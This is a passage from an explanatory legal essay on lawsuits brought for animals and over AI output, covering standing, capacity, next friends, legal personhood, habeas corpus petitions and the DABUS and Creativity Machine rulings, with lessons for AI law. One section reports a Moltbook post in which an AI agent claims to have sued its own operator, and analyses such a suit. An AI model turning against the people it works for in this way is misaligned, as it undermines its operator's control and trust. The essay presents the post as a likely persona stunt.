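# Failed lawsuits for animals and AI systems, and their lessons for AI law

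## What were these cases, and what must a court decide before hearing one?

Since the early 2000s, lawyers in the United States and elsewhere have gone to court on behalf of animals and over the work of machines. Some named whales, a monkey or a horse as the plaintiff. Others asked judges to release chimpanzees and elephants from the zoos and private owners that held them. One American inventor, Stephen Thaler, asked patent and copyright offices in many countries to record an artificial intelligence (AI) system as the inventor or author of something he wanted to own. Almost all of these attempts failed, but on different grounds, and those grounds determine how much a later court can learn from each case in a dispute over an AI system.

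In 2011 a wildlife photographer, David Slater, left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, and a crested macaque known as Naruto allegedly took several pictures of himself with it. Slater published the pictures in a 2014 book that identified him and a company as the copyright owners. A year later People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an American campaign group, and Antje Engelhardt, who had studied Naruto since his birth, sued in the macaque's name. As Circuit Judge Bea (2018) recounted in *Naruto v. Slater*, they wanted a judgment that Naruto was the author and owner of the photographs. The court ruled against them even though PETA had already settled. According to ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*, Slater agreed in the settlement to give 25 percent of future gross revenue from the photo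 to charities for monkeys in Indonesia.

The other dispute began on 17 October 2018, when Thaler applied for a British patent on a new kind of food or beverage container and stated on the form that he was not the inventor. He attributed the invention to DABUS, an AI system he owned, whose name stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience" (Reddie & Grose, *The Supreme Court puts the question of AI owned inventions to rest*, 2023). The patent office asked him to name a person. His attorney replied that DABUS alone had conceived the invention, and Thaler claimed the patent as the machine's owner. Writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, Kitchin (2023) rejected the application. The court held that a machine cannot be an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 and that owning the machine does not give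 anyone a right to patent what it produces, as Fieldfisher's *Supreme Court rules that an AI machine is not an inventor* explains.

Naruto would have owned a copyright if PETA had won, but DABUS would have gained nothing from a win for Thaler, who would have owned the patent himself.

### Three kinds of claim

Some of the cases are suits in the nonhuman's own name. Liebman (2024), in *Animal Plaintiffs*, counted at least thirty-five American lawsuits that name animals as parties, including petitions for release. Many were environmental suits that listed a bird or a squirrel first among the plaintiffs, alongside a conservation group. Often nobody objected to the animal's presence, since the group could sue anyway. In the whales' case, however, the sole plaintiff was the "Cetacean Community", a name that a self-appointed attorney had given to all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins.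 The attorney wanted an order making the US government carry out environmental reviews before the Navy used a loud submarine-hunting sonar in wartime or under heightened threat (Fletcher, 2004, *Cetacean Community v. Bush*).

Petitions for release use habeas corpus, a court procedure for challenging unlawful confinement. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American legal charity, has brought most of them, beginning with two chimpanzees in 2013. A typical petition concerns Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who have spent decades in a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reported that their lawyers asked for a hearing on whether the elephants could go to a sanctuary. The petition sought no money or property for them.

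Thaler's applications belong to a third kind, in which the owner of an AI system wants the resulting rights for himself. Besides the DABUS patents, he sought a US copyright registration that named another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as sole author. India's Copyright Office refused an application that listed DABUS as an author after Thaler declined to change the authorship details (Thyagarajan, *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*). The Artificial Inventor Project, the campaign behind the patent applications, lists its aims in *Resources* as intellectual property rights in AI output, honest labelling of that output, and clear title to it. Press coverage often obscures who would hold the rights. For instance, Mills (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, describes the American ruling as saying that AI systems cannot hold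 copyright, although Thaler never asked that one should.

### The questions a court asks, in order

An American federal court first decides whether the plaintiff has constitutional standing. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and judges take this to mean that a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, a connection between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a favourable ruling would remedy it. Congress cannot excuse a plaintiff from this requirement. The whales alleged tissue damage and disrupted feeding and mating. Fletcher saw no reason why Article III would stop Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name, and Bea, who had to follow that precedent, accepted that Naruto's alleged economic loss was enough.

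Even a plaintiff with a real injury must have capacity to sue, meaning that the law lets that kind of entity be a party to a lawsuit. In a 1993 case about a dolphin named Kama, a federal judge in Massachusetts reasoned that animals lack capacity under the federal procedural rules because they are their owners' property, and allowed Kama's name to be removed from the title of the case.

Then someone has to speak for a party who cannot instruct a lawyer. A next friend is a person the law allows to sue for someone who cannot, such as a child or a prisoner. The next friend must explain why the real party cannot appear and must be truly dedicated to that party's interests. Federal courts in California and the neighbouring western states test that dedication by looking for a significant relationship. Engelhardt had followed Naruto all his life, but she withdrew during the appeal, and PETA claimed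 no closer tie to him than to any other animal. The judges agreed that PETA did not qualify, but the majority still went on to the copyright statute. Judge N. Randy Smith thought the court had no power to do so, partly because a judgment won or lost by the wrong representative could bar the real party from ever suing.

The fourth question is statutory standing, which is whether the law the plaintiff is suing under gives that plaintiff the right to sue. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, and its definition of "person" includes individuals, corporations and foreign governments. Fletcher concluded that the definition does not include the animals the Act protects. A plaintiff without statutory standing has no claim under that law, but this does not take away the court's jurisdiction, as the lack of a case or controversy under Article III would.

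Only then does the court consider the merits, meaning whether the defendant did anything unlawful. No court decided whether the Navy broke environmental law in the whales' case or whether Slater infringed a copyright in Naruto's. Losing at one step does not settle the later ones. For example, in 2003, the year before the whales lost their appeal, a federal court in California permanently restricted the Navy's routine peacetime use of the same sonar in waters rich in marine life. The plaintiff in that case was the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation whose right to sue raised none of the whales' difficulties.

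Article III does not bind state courts, which hear most of the petitions for animals, and state judges can use "standing" more loosely than federal judges do. In Pennsylvania, Judge Mary McGinley held that five elephants were not "persons" under the state's habeas statute and that the petitioners therefore lacked standing. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, adopted McGinley's opinion on appeal. The Nonhuman Rights Project had wanted the personhood question to wait for a full hearing, but McGinley treated it as a preliminary matter, so the case ended before any hearing on how the elephants lived.

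Thaler was a human applicant acting for himself, so capacity and next friends were not an issue. His British case depended on the patent statute's requirement that he name on a form the person he believed to be the inventor and say how he had acquired the right to the patent. The judges accepted for the purposes of the appeal that the container was new and not obvious.

### What a legal person is

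A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Humans and corporations are both legal persons, so a company can own a building, sign a lease and sue its tenant. Ships are an older example. Fletcher cited a 1954 dispute over a collision in which a ship brought a counterclaim as the "injured party". New Zealand's legislature gave legal status to the Whanganui River in 2017. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, traces legal personhood back to Roman law, which let towns and religious bodies act as legal subjects, and argues that governments have extended it for practical ends, such as keeping obligations in force when an institution's members change.

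Legal personhood can also be partial. A corporation is a person when it signs a contract, but it cannot be imprisoned, so Smith reasoned that "person" in the federal habeas statute cannot include corporations. In 2021 a federal court in Ohio let lawyers for a herd of Colombian hippopotamuses treat the animals as "interested persons" under a law on gathering evidence, so that the lawyers could question two experts on sterilising wildlife. The herd descends from hippos imported by the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar. According to Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice*, these are the only animals that an American court has declared legal persons in even a limited sense, and the order had no practical effect on their status.

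None of this depends on having a mind. A corporation is a legal person although it has no experiences, and Nancy Cruzan, the plaintiff in a 1990 US Supreme Court case, remained a legal person while in a persistent vegetative state. Conversely, the Colorado Supreme Court refused habeas corpus to five elephants and said the answer would be the same for any nonhuman animal "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be". McGinley called elephants "extraordinary" and "remarkable" but dismissed their case.

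Moral status is a separate question, about whether a being's interests matter for its own sake. Legislators who believe they do can protect the being without letting it sue. Cruelty laws work this way, since prosecutors enforce them against humans. Fletcher even wrote that animals have "many legal rights" in the same opinion that rejected the whales' suit. Liebman argues that if this is so, animals are already legal persons, because a person is a holder of rights or duties. Most courts that have faced the question have declined to recognize animals as legal persons.

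### Holdings, passing remarks and test cases

Only a ruling's holding, the part necessary to the result, binds later judges. Lawyers call the rest dicta, or remarks made in passing. The standard example in this field involves the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird. In a 1988 opinion, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that the bird "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". Two trial courts later relied on that sentence to let other animals sue, and the whales' attorney relied on it too. Fletcher found that nobody in the palila case had disputed the bird's standing, and that the Sierra Club and other plaintiffs could have continued the suit without the bird. He concluded that the sentence was one of a few "rhetorical flourishes" and was not binding.

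Fletcher admitted that the line between binding rulings and side remarks can be hard to draw, because his court also treats a point as binding if judges resolved it after reasoned consideration, even if the result did not strictly depend on it. Under that rule, his remarks on Article III controlled Naruto's case fourteen years later, even though the whales had lost on other grounds.

Judges sometimes state the limits of their own rulings. Kitchin wrote that the DABUS appeal was not about whether inventions generated autonomously by AI ought to be patentable, the Law Gazette reported. Kunselman's court labelled the Pennsylvania decision non-precedential. On 2 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to review the Creativity Machine case, leaving the lower court's ruling in place without expressing a view on it.

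Kitchin also described the DABUS appeal as "one of a number of test cases". A test case is a lawsuit brought mainly to obtain a ruling on a legal question, with facts or parties chosen for that purpose. The whales' suit, the macaque's suit, and the petitions for chimpanzees and elephants also fit this definition.

### The main cases

The petitions for release produced the longest series of rulings. Fahey (2026), a former judge of New York's highest court, traced the New York rulings for the Hawaiʻi justices in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, starting with an appellate decision of 2014. In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court denied an appeal on behalf of chimpanzees in a zoo (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). The Hawaiʻi case was still open when Ladao (2026) covered the argument in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on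 the rights of elephants*. In patent law, an inventor must be a natural person in the United States, Europe and India, according to Singh, Sareen and Joshi in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*.

| Year | Forum | Claim | Result | Ground | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | US Ninth Circuit | Whales and dolphins against Navy sonar | Dismissed | No statutory standing | Fletcher |
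| 2014–2018 | New York courts | Release of the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko | Refused | Chiefly, a chimpanzee is not a "person" for habeas corpus | Fahey |
| 2018 | US Ninth Circuit | Macaque's copyright in photographs | Dismissed | No statutory standing | Bea |
| 2021 | US district court, Ohio | Hippopotamuses' request for expert evidence | Granted | Treated as "interested persons" | Reason |
| 2021 | European Patent Office | Thaler's patents, DABUS as inventor | Refused | Inventor must be a person | Kitchin |
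| 2022 | New York Court of Appeals | Release of the elephant Happy | Refused, 5–2 | Habeas corpus protects humans | Reason |
| 2022 | US Federal Circuit | Thaler's patents, DABUS as inventor | Refused | Inventor must be a natural person | Singh and colleagues |
| 2023 | UK Supreme Court | Thaler's patents, DABUS as inventor | Refused | Inventor must be a person; ownership gives no title | Kitchin |
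| 2025 | Colorado Supreme Court | Release of five elephants | Refused | Habeas corpus does not extend to nonhuman animals | Reason |
| 2025–2026 | US D.C. Circuit; Supreme Court declined review | Thaler's copyright, Creativity Machine as author | Refused | Human-authorship requirement | Mills |
| 2026 | Michigan Supreme Court | Release of zoo chimpanzees | Appeal denied | Earlier refusal stands | Pluta |
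| 2026 | Pennsylvania Superior Court | Release of five elephants | Refused | Elephant is not a "person" under the habeas statute | Kunselman |
| 2026 | Hawaiʻi Supreme Court | Hearing on release of Mari and Vaigai | Argued 9 November, undecided | None yet | Angarone |

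## Can an animal be the plaintiff in a lawsuit?

An animal can sue in its own name in an American federal court only if Congress has passed a law that plainly allows it, and Congress has passed no such law. The Ninth Circuit adopted this rule in 2004, when it ruled against the whales, and applied it to the macaque in 2018. The 2004 judges thought the Constitution allowed Congress to let animals sue. All three judges in 2018 thought the earlier panel was wrong about constitutional standing, but they split over what a court should do when nobody is entitled to speak for the plaintiff.

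### The whales' suit

Lanny Sinkin, the whales' self-appointed lawyer, accused the Navy of breaking three environmental laws. The trial judge dismissed the case at the outset. On appeal, Fletcher asked whether the Constitution permits an animal to be a plaintiff, and then whether any of the laws in the case allowed animals to sue.

He found nothing in the text of Article III of the Constitution that reserves the federal courts for humans. He accepted that an animal cannot take part in a lawsuit as a competent adult can. But neither can a corporation, a trust, a ship or a baby, and courts hear suits in all of their names. He quoted the law professor Christopher Stone, who wrote in 1972 that lawyers already deal with many "inanimate rights holders".

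Fletcher's conclusion covered only suits in an animal's name that a statute authorises. He wrote that Article III "does not compel the conclusion" that such suits are outside the courts' power. He then had to look for a statute that authorised this one.

The Endangered Species Act was the most promising, because its definition of the "person" who may sue includes "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and a whale might be an entity. Fletcher read that definition alongside the others in the Act and concluded that animals are "the protected rather than the protectors". Congress had defined "fish or wildlife" separately, as any member of the animal kingdom, and had authorized "persons" to sue on their behalf.

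The other two laws provided less support for Sinkin's case. The Marine Mammal Protection Act forbids anyone to harass, hunt, capture or kill a marine mammal without permission, but it gives a right to sue only to permit applicants and parties who oppose a permit. The National Environmental Policy Act requires the government to study the environmental effects of major projects, but it does not expressly let anyone sue. People who want to enforce either law therefore usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a "person" harmed by a federal agency ask a court to review the agency's actions.

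Courts read the Administrative Procedure Act generously, requiring only that a plaintiff's interests be "arguably within the zone of interests" that the underlying law protects. A whale's interest in keeping its hearing is surely within the zone of a law that protects marine mammals. But Fletcher held that this generosity helps decide which persons may sue and does not change what a person is. The Act's definition of "person" lists individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and organisations, but not animals. Sinkin also argued that the cetaceans together were an "association". Fletcher replied that an association can normally sue only if its members could, that nothing showed the whales had formed one, and that a law dictionary defines the word as a gathering of people.

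He closed with a rule from the judge who had ruled against Kama the dolphin in 1993. If Congress and the President had meant to take "the extraordinary step" of letting animals sue, they "could, and should, have said so plainly". Under this clear-statement rule, courts will not read an unusual right into a statute that does not state it plainly. The rule keeps judges from making a very large change by accident because a definition was loosely drafted. It also means an animal's lawyer gains little by showing that a statute's ordinary words could be stretched to cover the client.

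### The macaque's suit

The trial judge in Naruto's case skipped the constitutional question and held that the Copyright Act did not let a macaque sue. On appeal, Judge Bea had to address the constitutional question first, and an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling bound him. A three-judge panel of that court must follow an earlier panel's ruling unless the Supreme Court or a larger en banc panel has overruled it.

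Bea disliked the precedent he had to follow and complained about the double negative in Fletcher's sentence. He nevertheless concluded that if nothing in Article III excludes animals, a court cannot exclude them simply for being animals. The whales had alleged bodily injury and Naruto alleged lost money, but Bea thought this difference did not matter, because courts have always heard disputes about property as well as injuries.

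This made constitutional standing easy to satisfy. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the start, the judges assume that the factual claims in the complaint are true. The complaint alleged that Naruto was the author and owner of the photographs, that he had lost money because Slater published them, and that a judgment could remedy the loss. The court accepted these allegations as sufficient without asking whether a macaque can own anything or how he would use the royalties.

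In a long footnote, Bea urged his court to reconsider the 2004 ruling. He noted that no other court had found that animals have constitutional standing, and that Congress has never authorised them to sue in their own names. He also argued that animals "do not possess cognizable interests", meaning interests that the law recognises, so they have nothing to protect in court unless Congress decides otherwise. This last argument seems weak, because it assumes what is in dispute. Fletcher had listed federal and state laws that punish people for mistreating animals, and Bea does not address them in the footnote. In August 2018 the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case with a larger panel, so the 2004 ruling still binds federal judges in the western states.

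Bea read the whales' case as holding that animals have statutory standing if and only if Congress plainly says so in a statute. The Copyright Act does not mention animal plaintiffs, so Naruto lost.

PETA objected that corporations sue under the Copyright Act although the Act does not expressly authorise them to. Bea answered that the Supreme Court had already treated corporations as persons, and that humans, not animals, form and own them. PETA also argued that the whales' case was special because the defendant was the government, which cannot be sued without its consent, and courts read such consent narrowly. Bea replied that Fletcher had never mentioned this principle.

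He then relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. An author who has signed away a copyright can cancel the deal after a set number of years, and if the author has died, this right passes to the author's "widow or widower", children and grandchildren. Other provisions cover an author's children, "whether legitimate or not". Bea thought these words "all imply humanity", because animals do not marry or have heirs who can inherit property.

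The Act's references to an author's widow suggest that Congress had human authors in mind, even though the Act also treats a company as the author of what its employees write at work. Congress expressly excluded employees' works from these cancellation rules, which suggests that it assumed a human author wherever it made no such exception. Naruto would have lost under the clear-statement rule even without the family provisions, and that rule also applies to statutes that never mention a family. The question of who counts as an author came up directly only in Thaler's later case about the Creativity Machine.

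### Who can speak for an animal?

Naruto could not hire a lawyer, so PETA sued as his next friend. The leading case on next friends is *Whitmore v. Arkansas*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1990. Ronald Simmons, whom an Arkansas court had sentenced to death, had given up his right to appeal. Jonas Whitmore, another death row prisoner, tried to appeal for him. The Court did not let him, because Simmons was competent and had chosen not to appeal.

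*Whitmore* requires a would-be next friend to prove that the real party is unable to appear and that the next friend is truly dedicated to that party's interests. The Supreme Court said only that earlier cases had "further suggested" that the next friend must have a significant relationship with the real party, but the Ninth Circuit requires one. It used that requirement to turn away a coalition of clergy, lawyers and professors who wanted to sue for the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The requirement is meant to stop people with a general political grievance from suing over someone else's injury. In an earlier death penalty case, Justice William Rehnquist had warned that even a well-meaning next friend may turn the real party into "a pawn to be manipulated on a chessboard larger than his own case".

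PETA had no such tie to Naruto, and all three judges could have stopped there. They went further and said that no animal can have a next friend, for slightly different reasons. Bea looked at what Congress had authorised. Federal law allows next friends for prisoners who challenge their detention and for "a minor or an incompetent person", and he applied the clear-statement rule to procedural rules as well as statutes. On this view, Congress could pass a law letting animals have next friends.

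Judge Smith read *Whitmore* as limiting next friends to the kinds of people who have traditionally had them, namely prisoners, children and adults who lack mental capacity. He had "grave doubts" that even Congress could add animals to the list. He reasoned that Article III limits federal courts to real disputes, and that only long practice excuses a next friend from having an injury of his own. If he is right, Congress has much less power to let animals sue than Fletcher's invitation suggests.

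Smith also had practical objections. When a next friend sues for a baby, a judge can assume that the baby would want to keep inherited property, because all humans have roughly similar interests. Judges likewise assume that a prisoner wants to be free. But nobody knows whether a macaque wants to own a copyright, so the organisation that sues for him can attribute its own goals to him, and he can never correct it. Smith also argued that rights come with duties, such as paying tax on royalties and not deliberately injuring others. If Naruto can own property, someone must explain whether he can also be taxed or sued, and who would answer for him.

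Part of this argument would apply equally to newborn babies, who do not understand tax but can still own property, with a guardian filing the forms. The objection that an animal's wishes are unknown is much stronger for a copyright than for a painful injury. Whales presumably do not want burst blood vessels, and Smith did not explain why a judge could not assume this.

Smith thought a court had no power to decide a case brought by the wrong representative, because a defeat could permanently bar the real party from suing. He wanted to dismiss the appeal and cancel the trial judge's ruling on copyright, so that a proper representative could still sue. This would have helped Naruto little, since Smith also thought that no animal could ever have such a representative.

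The majority replied that the federal rules require a judge to make sure an incompetent party has adequate protection, but do not always require a next friend. In a 1946 case, for instance, an appeals court upheld a judgment against a child who had a lawyer but no guardian. Bea found that competent lawyers had protected Naruto's interests until the judges took the case for decision. The whales had no next friend at all, he added, and their case had gone ahead. He wrote that it "cannot be the law" that animals can sue with no representative but must be turned away if they come with an inadequate one.

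Smith answered that the people in the majority's examples had all sued for themselves or been sued, and that no stranger had started a case on their behalf. He also pointed out that nobody had raised next friends in the whales' case, so the judges' silence could not have settled the question. Smith seems to have the better argument here. An injury to someone who has not complained does not, as he put it, become "public domain" for anyone to litigate. The majority's position also fits the facts poorly, because its opinion found Naruto adequately protected yet accused PETA of using him as "an unwitting pawn" when it settled. The majority agreed with Smith that, as policy, animals should not be able to sue, but Bea wrote that "we are not a legislature" and that the 2004 ruling bound him.

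### Orcas, a horse and a herd of hippopotamuses

In 2011 PETA sued the SeaWorld theme parks in the name of five performing orcas, including Tilikum. It relied on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude after the American Civil War. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2012. The judge held that the amendment protects only humans, and that the orcas therefore lacked constitutional standing. Bea later cited this ruling as evidence that the 2004 panel had been alone in its view. But the two decisions are easy to reconcile, because the whales in the 2004 case relied on laws that Congress had written to protect them, not on the Thirteenth Amendment.

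State courts do not have to follow Article III, and an Oregon case tested whether this makes it easier for an animal to sue. The owner of a horse named Justice had left him starving and frostbitten. She pleaded guilty to animal neglect and agreed to pay for the care he had already received, but he had lasting injuries that would cost far more to treat. In 2018 the Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaign group of lawyers, sued her in the horse's name for at least $100,000, with the head of a horse rescue charity as his guardian. Apart from having an animal as plaintiff, the claim was unusually strong. Oregon's cruelty law exists to protect animals like Justice, the owner had admitted breaking it, and it was clear that Justice would want his wounds treated.

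The trial judge still dismissed Justice's case, and in 2022 the Oregon Court of Appeals agreed. It held that Justice lacked the capacity to sue, which Oregon law gives only to human beings and to entities that the law has created. The case therefore ended at an earlier step than Naruto's, and the court did not need to decide what the cruelty law meant.

The Colombian hippopotamuses won their order in Ohio because their lawyers asked for much less. A lawyer in Colombia had sued there to stop the government from killing the herd, and a US law lets any "interested person" in a foreign case seek an order to gather evidence. The Animal Legal Defense Fund argued that the hippopotamuses qualified because Colombian law allows animals to be parties to lawsuits. No one opposed this argument, and the judge did not explain why a hippopotamus is a person. The order therefore has little value as a precedent,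 but it shows how an animal's legal status in one country can carry over into another, because the American court in effect accepted the herd's status in Colombia without question.

### Should animals be able to sue?

Liebman, a law professor and former Animal Legal Defense Fund lawyer, thinks courts treat the question as more important than it is. He thinks animals already have rights, so letting them sue would only add a way to enforce those rights. Justice's case shows why this could matter, since prosecutors decide which cruelty cases to bring, and a criminal sentence may not cover the victim's future needs. Conservation groups can sue over endangered species only if a human member has suffered an injury, such as losing the chance to watch the animals, so a case about harm to birds can depend on a birdwatcher's travel plans.

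Burke (2004), in *Can We Stand for It?*, proposed that Congress add an "animal-suit provision" to the Endangered Species Act, next to the existing provision for suits by citizens. This would satisfy the Ninth Circuit's rule, and Burke argued that it would fit the Act's purpose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued in 2000 that Congress could grant animals standing but had not done so.

Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University, is the best-known academic opponent of legal rights for animals. He argues that legal rights belong to a community of humans who can owe each other duties. In his view, babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities are members of this community even though they cannot carry out those duties, and corporations count because they represent the humans behind them. Cupp supports stronger animal welfare laws based on human responsibility. He worries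 that if courts grant rights based on intelligence, the rights of people with cognitive disabilities may eventually seem less secure.

Cupp's objection applies most directly to claims that some animals deserve rights because they are intelligent, an argument campaigners have often used to seek the release of chimpanzees and elephants by habeas corpus. It is weaker against a law like Burke's, because nobody would have to prove that a palila is intelligent. Congress would be choosing a convenient plaintiff to enforce duties it had already imposed on humans, much as courts let a ship appear as a party. Opponents could still fairly ask what such a law would achieve that a broader right for humans to sue would not, since a human would choose the lawyers and direct the case either way.

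### A lawsuit in the name of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own, such as writing code or answering email. In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* described one widely shared post, in which an agent said it had "filed a lawsuit" against its human. The agent complained of emotional distress and unpaid overtime because it had to debug code around the clock.

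Someone may have filed a lawsuit in the name of an AI agent from the social network Moltbook. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) reported "what appeared to be a lawsuit against a human" but named no court, and dismissed it as a stunt because an agent is neither a person nor a company in law. Struct's *moltbook ai agent sues a human by feb 28* lists the terms of a bet that paid out if a US court received a suit before March that named a Moltbook agent as plaintiff. Traders put about $663,000 through the market, and some of the last trades valued a "Yes" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so they evidently believed that someone had filed one. The bet paid even if the court threw the case out at once, which gave anyone who had bet on "Yes" a reason to file. No judgment on an AI agent's right to sue seems to have followed by late 2026.

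Suppose the overtime claim did reach a federal court in California, with the agent as sole plaintiff and the human who runs it as defendant. The claim would rest on the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main US law on minimum wages and overtime.

**Constitutional standing.** The agent would have a better chance here than most people expect. Its complaint would allege lost wages, and the Ninth Circuit accepted a macaque's allegation of lost money. Fletcher relied on the fact that Article III does not limit lawsuits to humans, and he compared animals with trusts and ships, which feel nothing. So the defendant could not win merely by showing that the agent has no feelings. A better defence would be that the agent has lost nothing, because it has no bank account and nothing to spend money on, and there would be nobody to pay if it won. Federal courts in other regions do not have to follow the Ninth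 Circuit and could adopt Bea's criticisms.

**Capacity.** Under the federal rules, a human's capacity to sue depends on the law of the place where he or she lives, and a corporation's on the law under which it was created. For most other parties, it depends on the law of the state where the court sits. The agent would therefore need that state's law to recognise it. A court that followed Oregon's approach would stop the case here, because an agent is neither a human being nor an entity created by law. The agent would even more clearly lack capacity in a state with a nonpersonhood statute, which declares that AI systems are not legal persons.

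The agent would need someone to act for it in court. Its operator is the obvious choice, but he is the defendant. A campaign group would face the same problem as PETA, and the rule on next friends covers only minors and incompetent persons. Unlike Naruto, the agent can state in clear English that it wants to be paid, which seems to answer Smith's complaint that nobody can ask. But the statement is poor evidence because, as Artificial Lawyer pointed out, people write the personas of their Moltbook agents and often want them to act as if they were rebelling. The agent's stated wishes may therefore be those of whoever wrote its persona. Smith's worry about final judgments would also be harder to resolve. If the operator runs ten copies of the agent, a court would have to decide whether a defeat for one binds the other nine.

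**Statutory standing.** Even if the case survived this far, it would very probably fail here. The Fair Labor Standards Act gives the right to sue to employees, and Congress defined an employee as "any individual employed by an employer". American judges have read "individual" in the Patent Act to mean a human being, which is why Thaler's patent applications failed in the United States. The clear-statement rule is about animals, but its reasoning applies equally well to software, since letting machines sue would be at least as extraordinary. The agent's lawyer might cite Bea's remark that corporations differ from animals because humans form and own them, and argue that humans also build and own AI agents. But a corporation can sue because a legislature has set up a procedure for creating one, with officers who act for it and assets that can pay its debts, and no comparable procedure exists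 for a program.

The judge would only then ask whether the operator owed any overtime. Smith's point about duties also applies to the agent. In 2026, the same court held that an AI agent cannot violate the federal hacking law, although the person using it might (Techdirt, *Ninth Circuit*, 2026).

An amendment that added AI agents to the definition of "employee" would solve the problem of statutory standing, as Burke's provision would for endangered animals. But Congress would also have to say who may act for the agent, how a court should choose between rival representatives, and who would hold the money. A state could instead create a new kind of legal entity for AI agents, with a registered representative and property of its own. This would give the agent capacity to sue, and many federal laws would then cover it without amendment, because they define "person" to include corporations, associations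 or other entities. The overtime law still would not cover it, since a corporation cannot be an employee either. Even if Congress let an agent sue through a next friend, the defendant could still raise Smith's doubt about whether Article III allows this.

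## Why did courts refuse to free chimpanzees and elephants by habeas corpus?

American courts have so far refused every habeas corpus petition they have decided for an animal, but their main reason has changed. In 2014 a New York court held that a chimpanzee cannot have legal rights because it cannot bear legal duties. In 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court relied on little more than the word "person" in a statute, which it read to mean a human. The change matters for AI systems because they will never be human, even if they learn to carry out duties.

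In a habeas case, the judge requires the custodian to justify the confinement and orders the captive's release if there is no lawful reason for it. The writ applies to private custodians as well as jailers. In New York, it is also part of the common law, which judges develop case by case, and the legislature can regulate its procedure but cannot narrow its scope. The Nonhuman Rights Project could therefore argue that judges were free to extend the writ to an animal without a new statute.

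### The petitions

In December 2013 a trial judge declined to open a habeas corpus case for Tommy, a chimpanzee in upstate New York owned by Patrick Lavery. An appeals panel agreed in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, an opinion by Peters (2014). The panel thought New York's habeas statute covered only procedure, so it looked to the common law rather than to the word "person" in the statute. It concluded that legal rights depend on an ability to bear duties and responsibilities, and that chimpanzees lack this ability. Steven Wise, the founder of the Nonhuman Rights Project and one of Tommy's lawyers, called this ground unprecedented in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*.

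The ruling on Tommy bound trial judges elsewhere in the state. In 2015 a Manhattan judge considered the case of Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, an online law library, she found that the Project was entitled to bring the case but that the ruling required her to refuse it.

The Project tried again to free Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Its lawyers argued that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, but that a court would still protect them from unlawful confinement. In 2017 a different appeals court rejected this argument because infants and comatose adults are human.

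New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear another appeal in May 2018. It accepts only about 5 percent of appeals, according to The Hastings Center's *Might Chimpanzees Have Legal Rights?* Judge Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, voted with his colleagues but stressed that they had not decided the merits. He thought judges should ask whether an intelligent animal who plans and appreciates life has a right to the law's protection against "arbitrary cruelties and enforced detentions", instead of whether a chimpanzee fits the definition of a person. He also wrote that a chimpanzee, even if arguably not a person, is "not merely a thing", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A judge just raised some deep questions about chimpanzees' legal rights* (2018).

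Fahey had left the court by the time it heard the case of Happy, an Asian elephant. Happy had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977 and apart from other elephants since 2006, although she could touch trunks with another elephant through a barrier. She was the first elephant known to recognise herself in a mirror. The Project did not claim that the zoo had broken any animal welfare law. Its experts described the memory, empathy and mourning of elephants in general but did not examine Happy's own situation. The zoo's staff said that even short moves had distressed her and that a transfer could damage her health. The trial judge found Happy to be "an intelligent, autonomous being" but regretfully considered herself bound by the earlier rulings.

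In June 2022 the New York Court of Appeals ruled against Happy by five votes to two in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote the majority opinion. Of the two dissenters, Judge Rowan Wilson would have sent the case back for a full hearing, and Judge Jenny Rivera would have ordered Happy's transfer at once. In December the court refused to hear the arguments again (*Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., etc. v James J. Breheny, etc*, 2022).

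In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court then ruled 6–0 against five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. It upheld the decision of a trial judge who had accepted, for the purposes of the zoo's motion to dismiss, that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but had found that the zoo was holding them under laws that allow zoos to keep elephants.

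A Michigan appeals court refused to free a group of zoo chimpanzees in 2025, and a Pennsylvania court rejected a similar petition in 2026. The Hawaiʻi petition to free the elephants Mari and Vaigai is still undecided.

### Rights and duties

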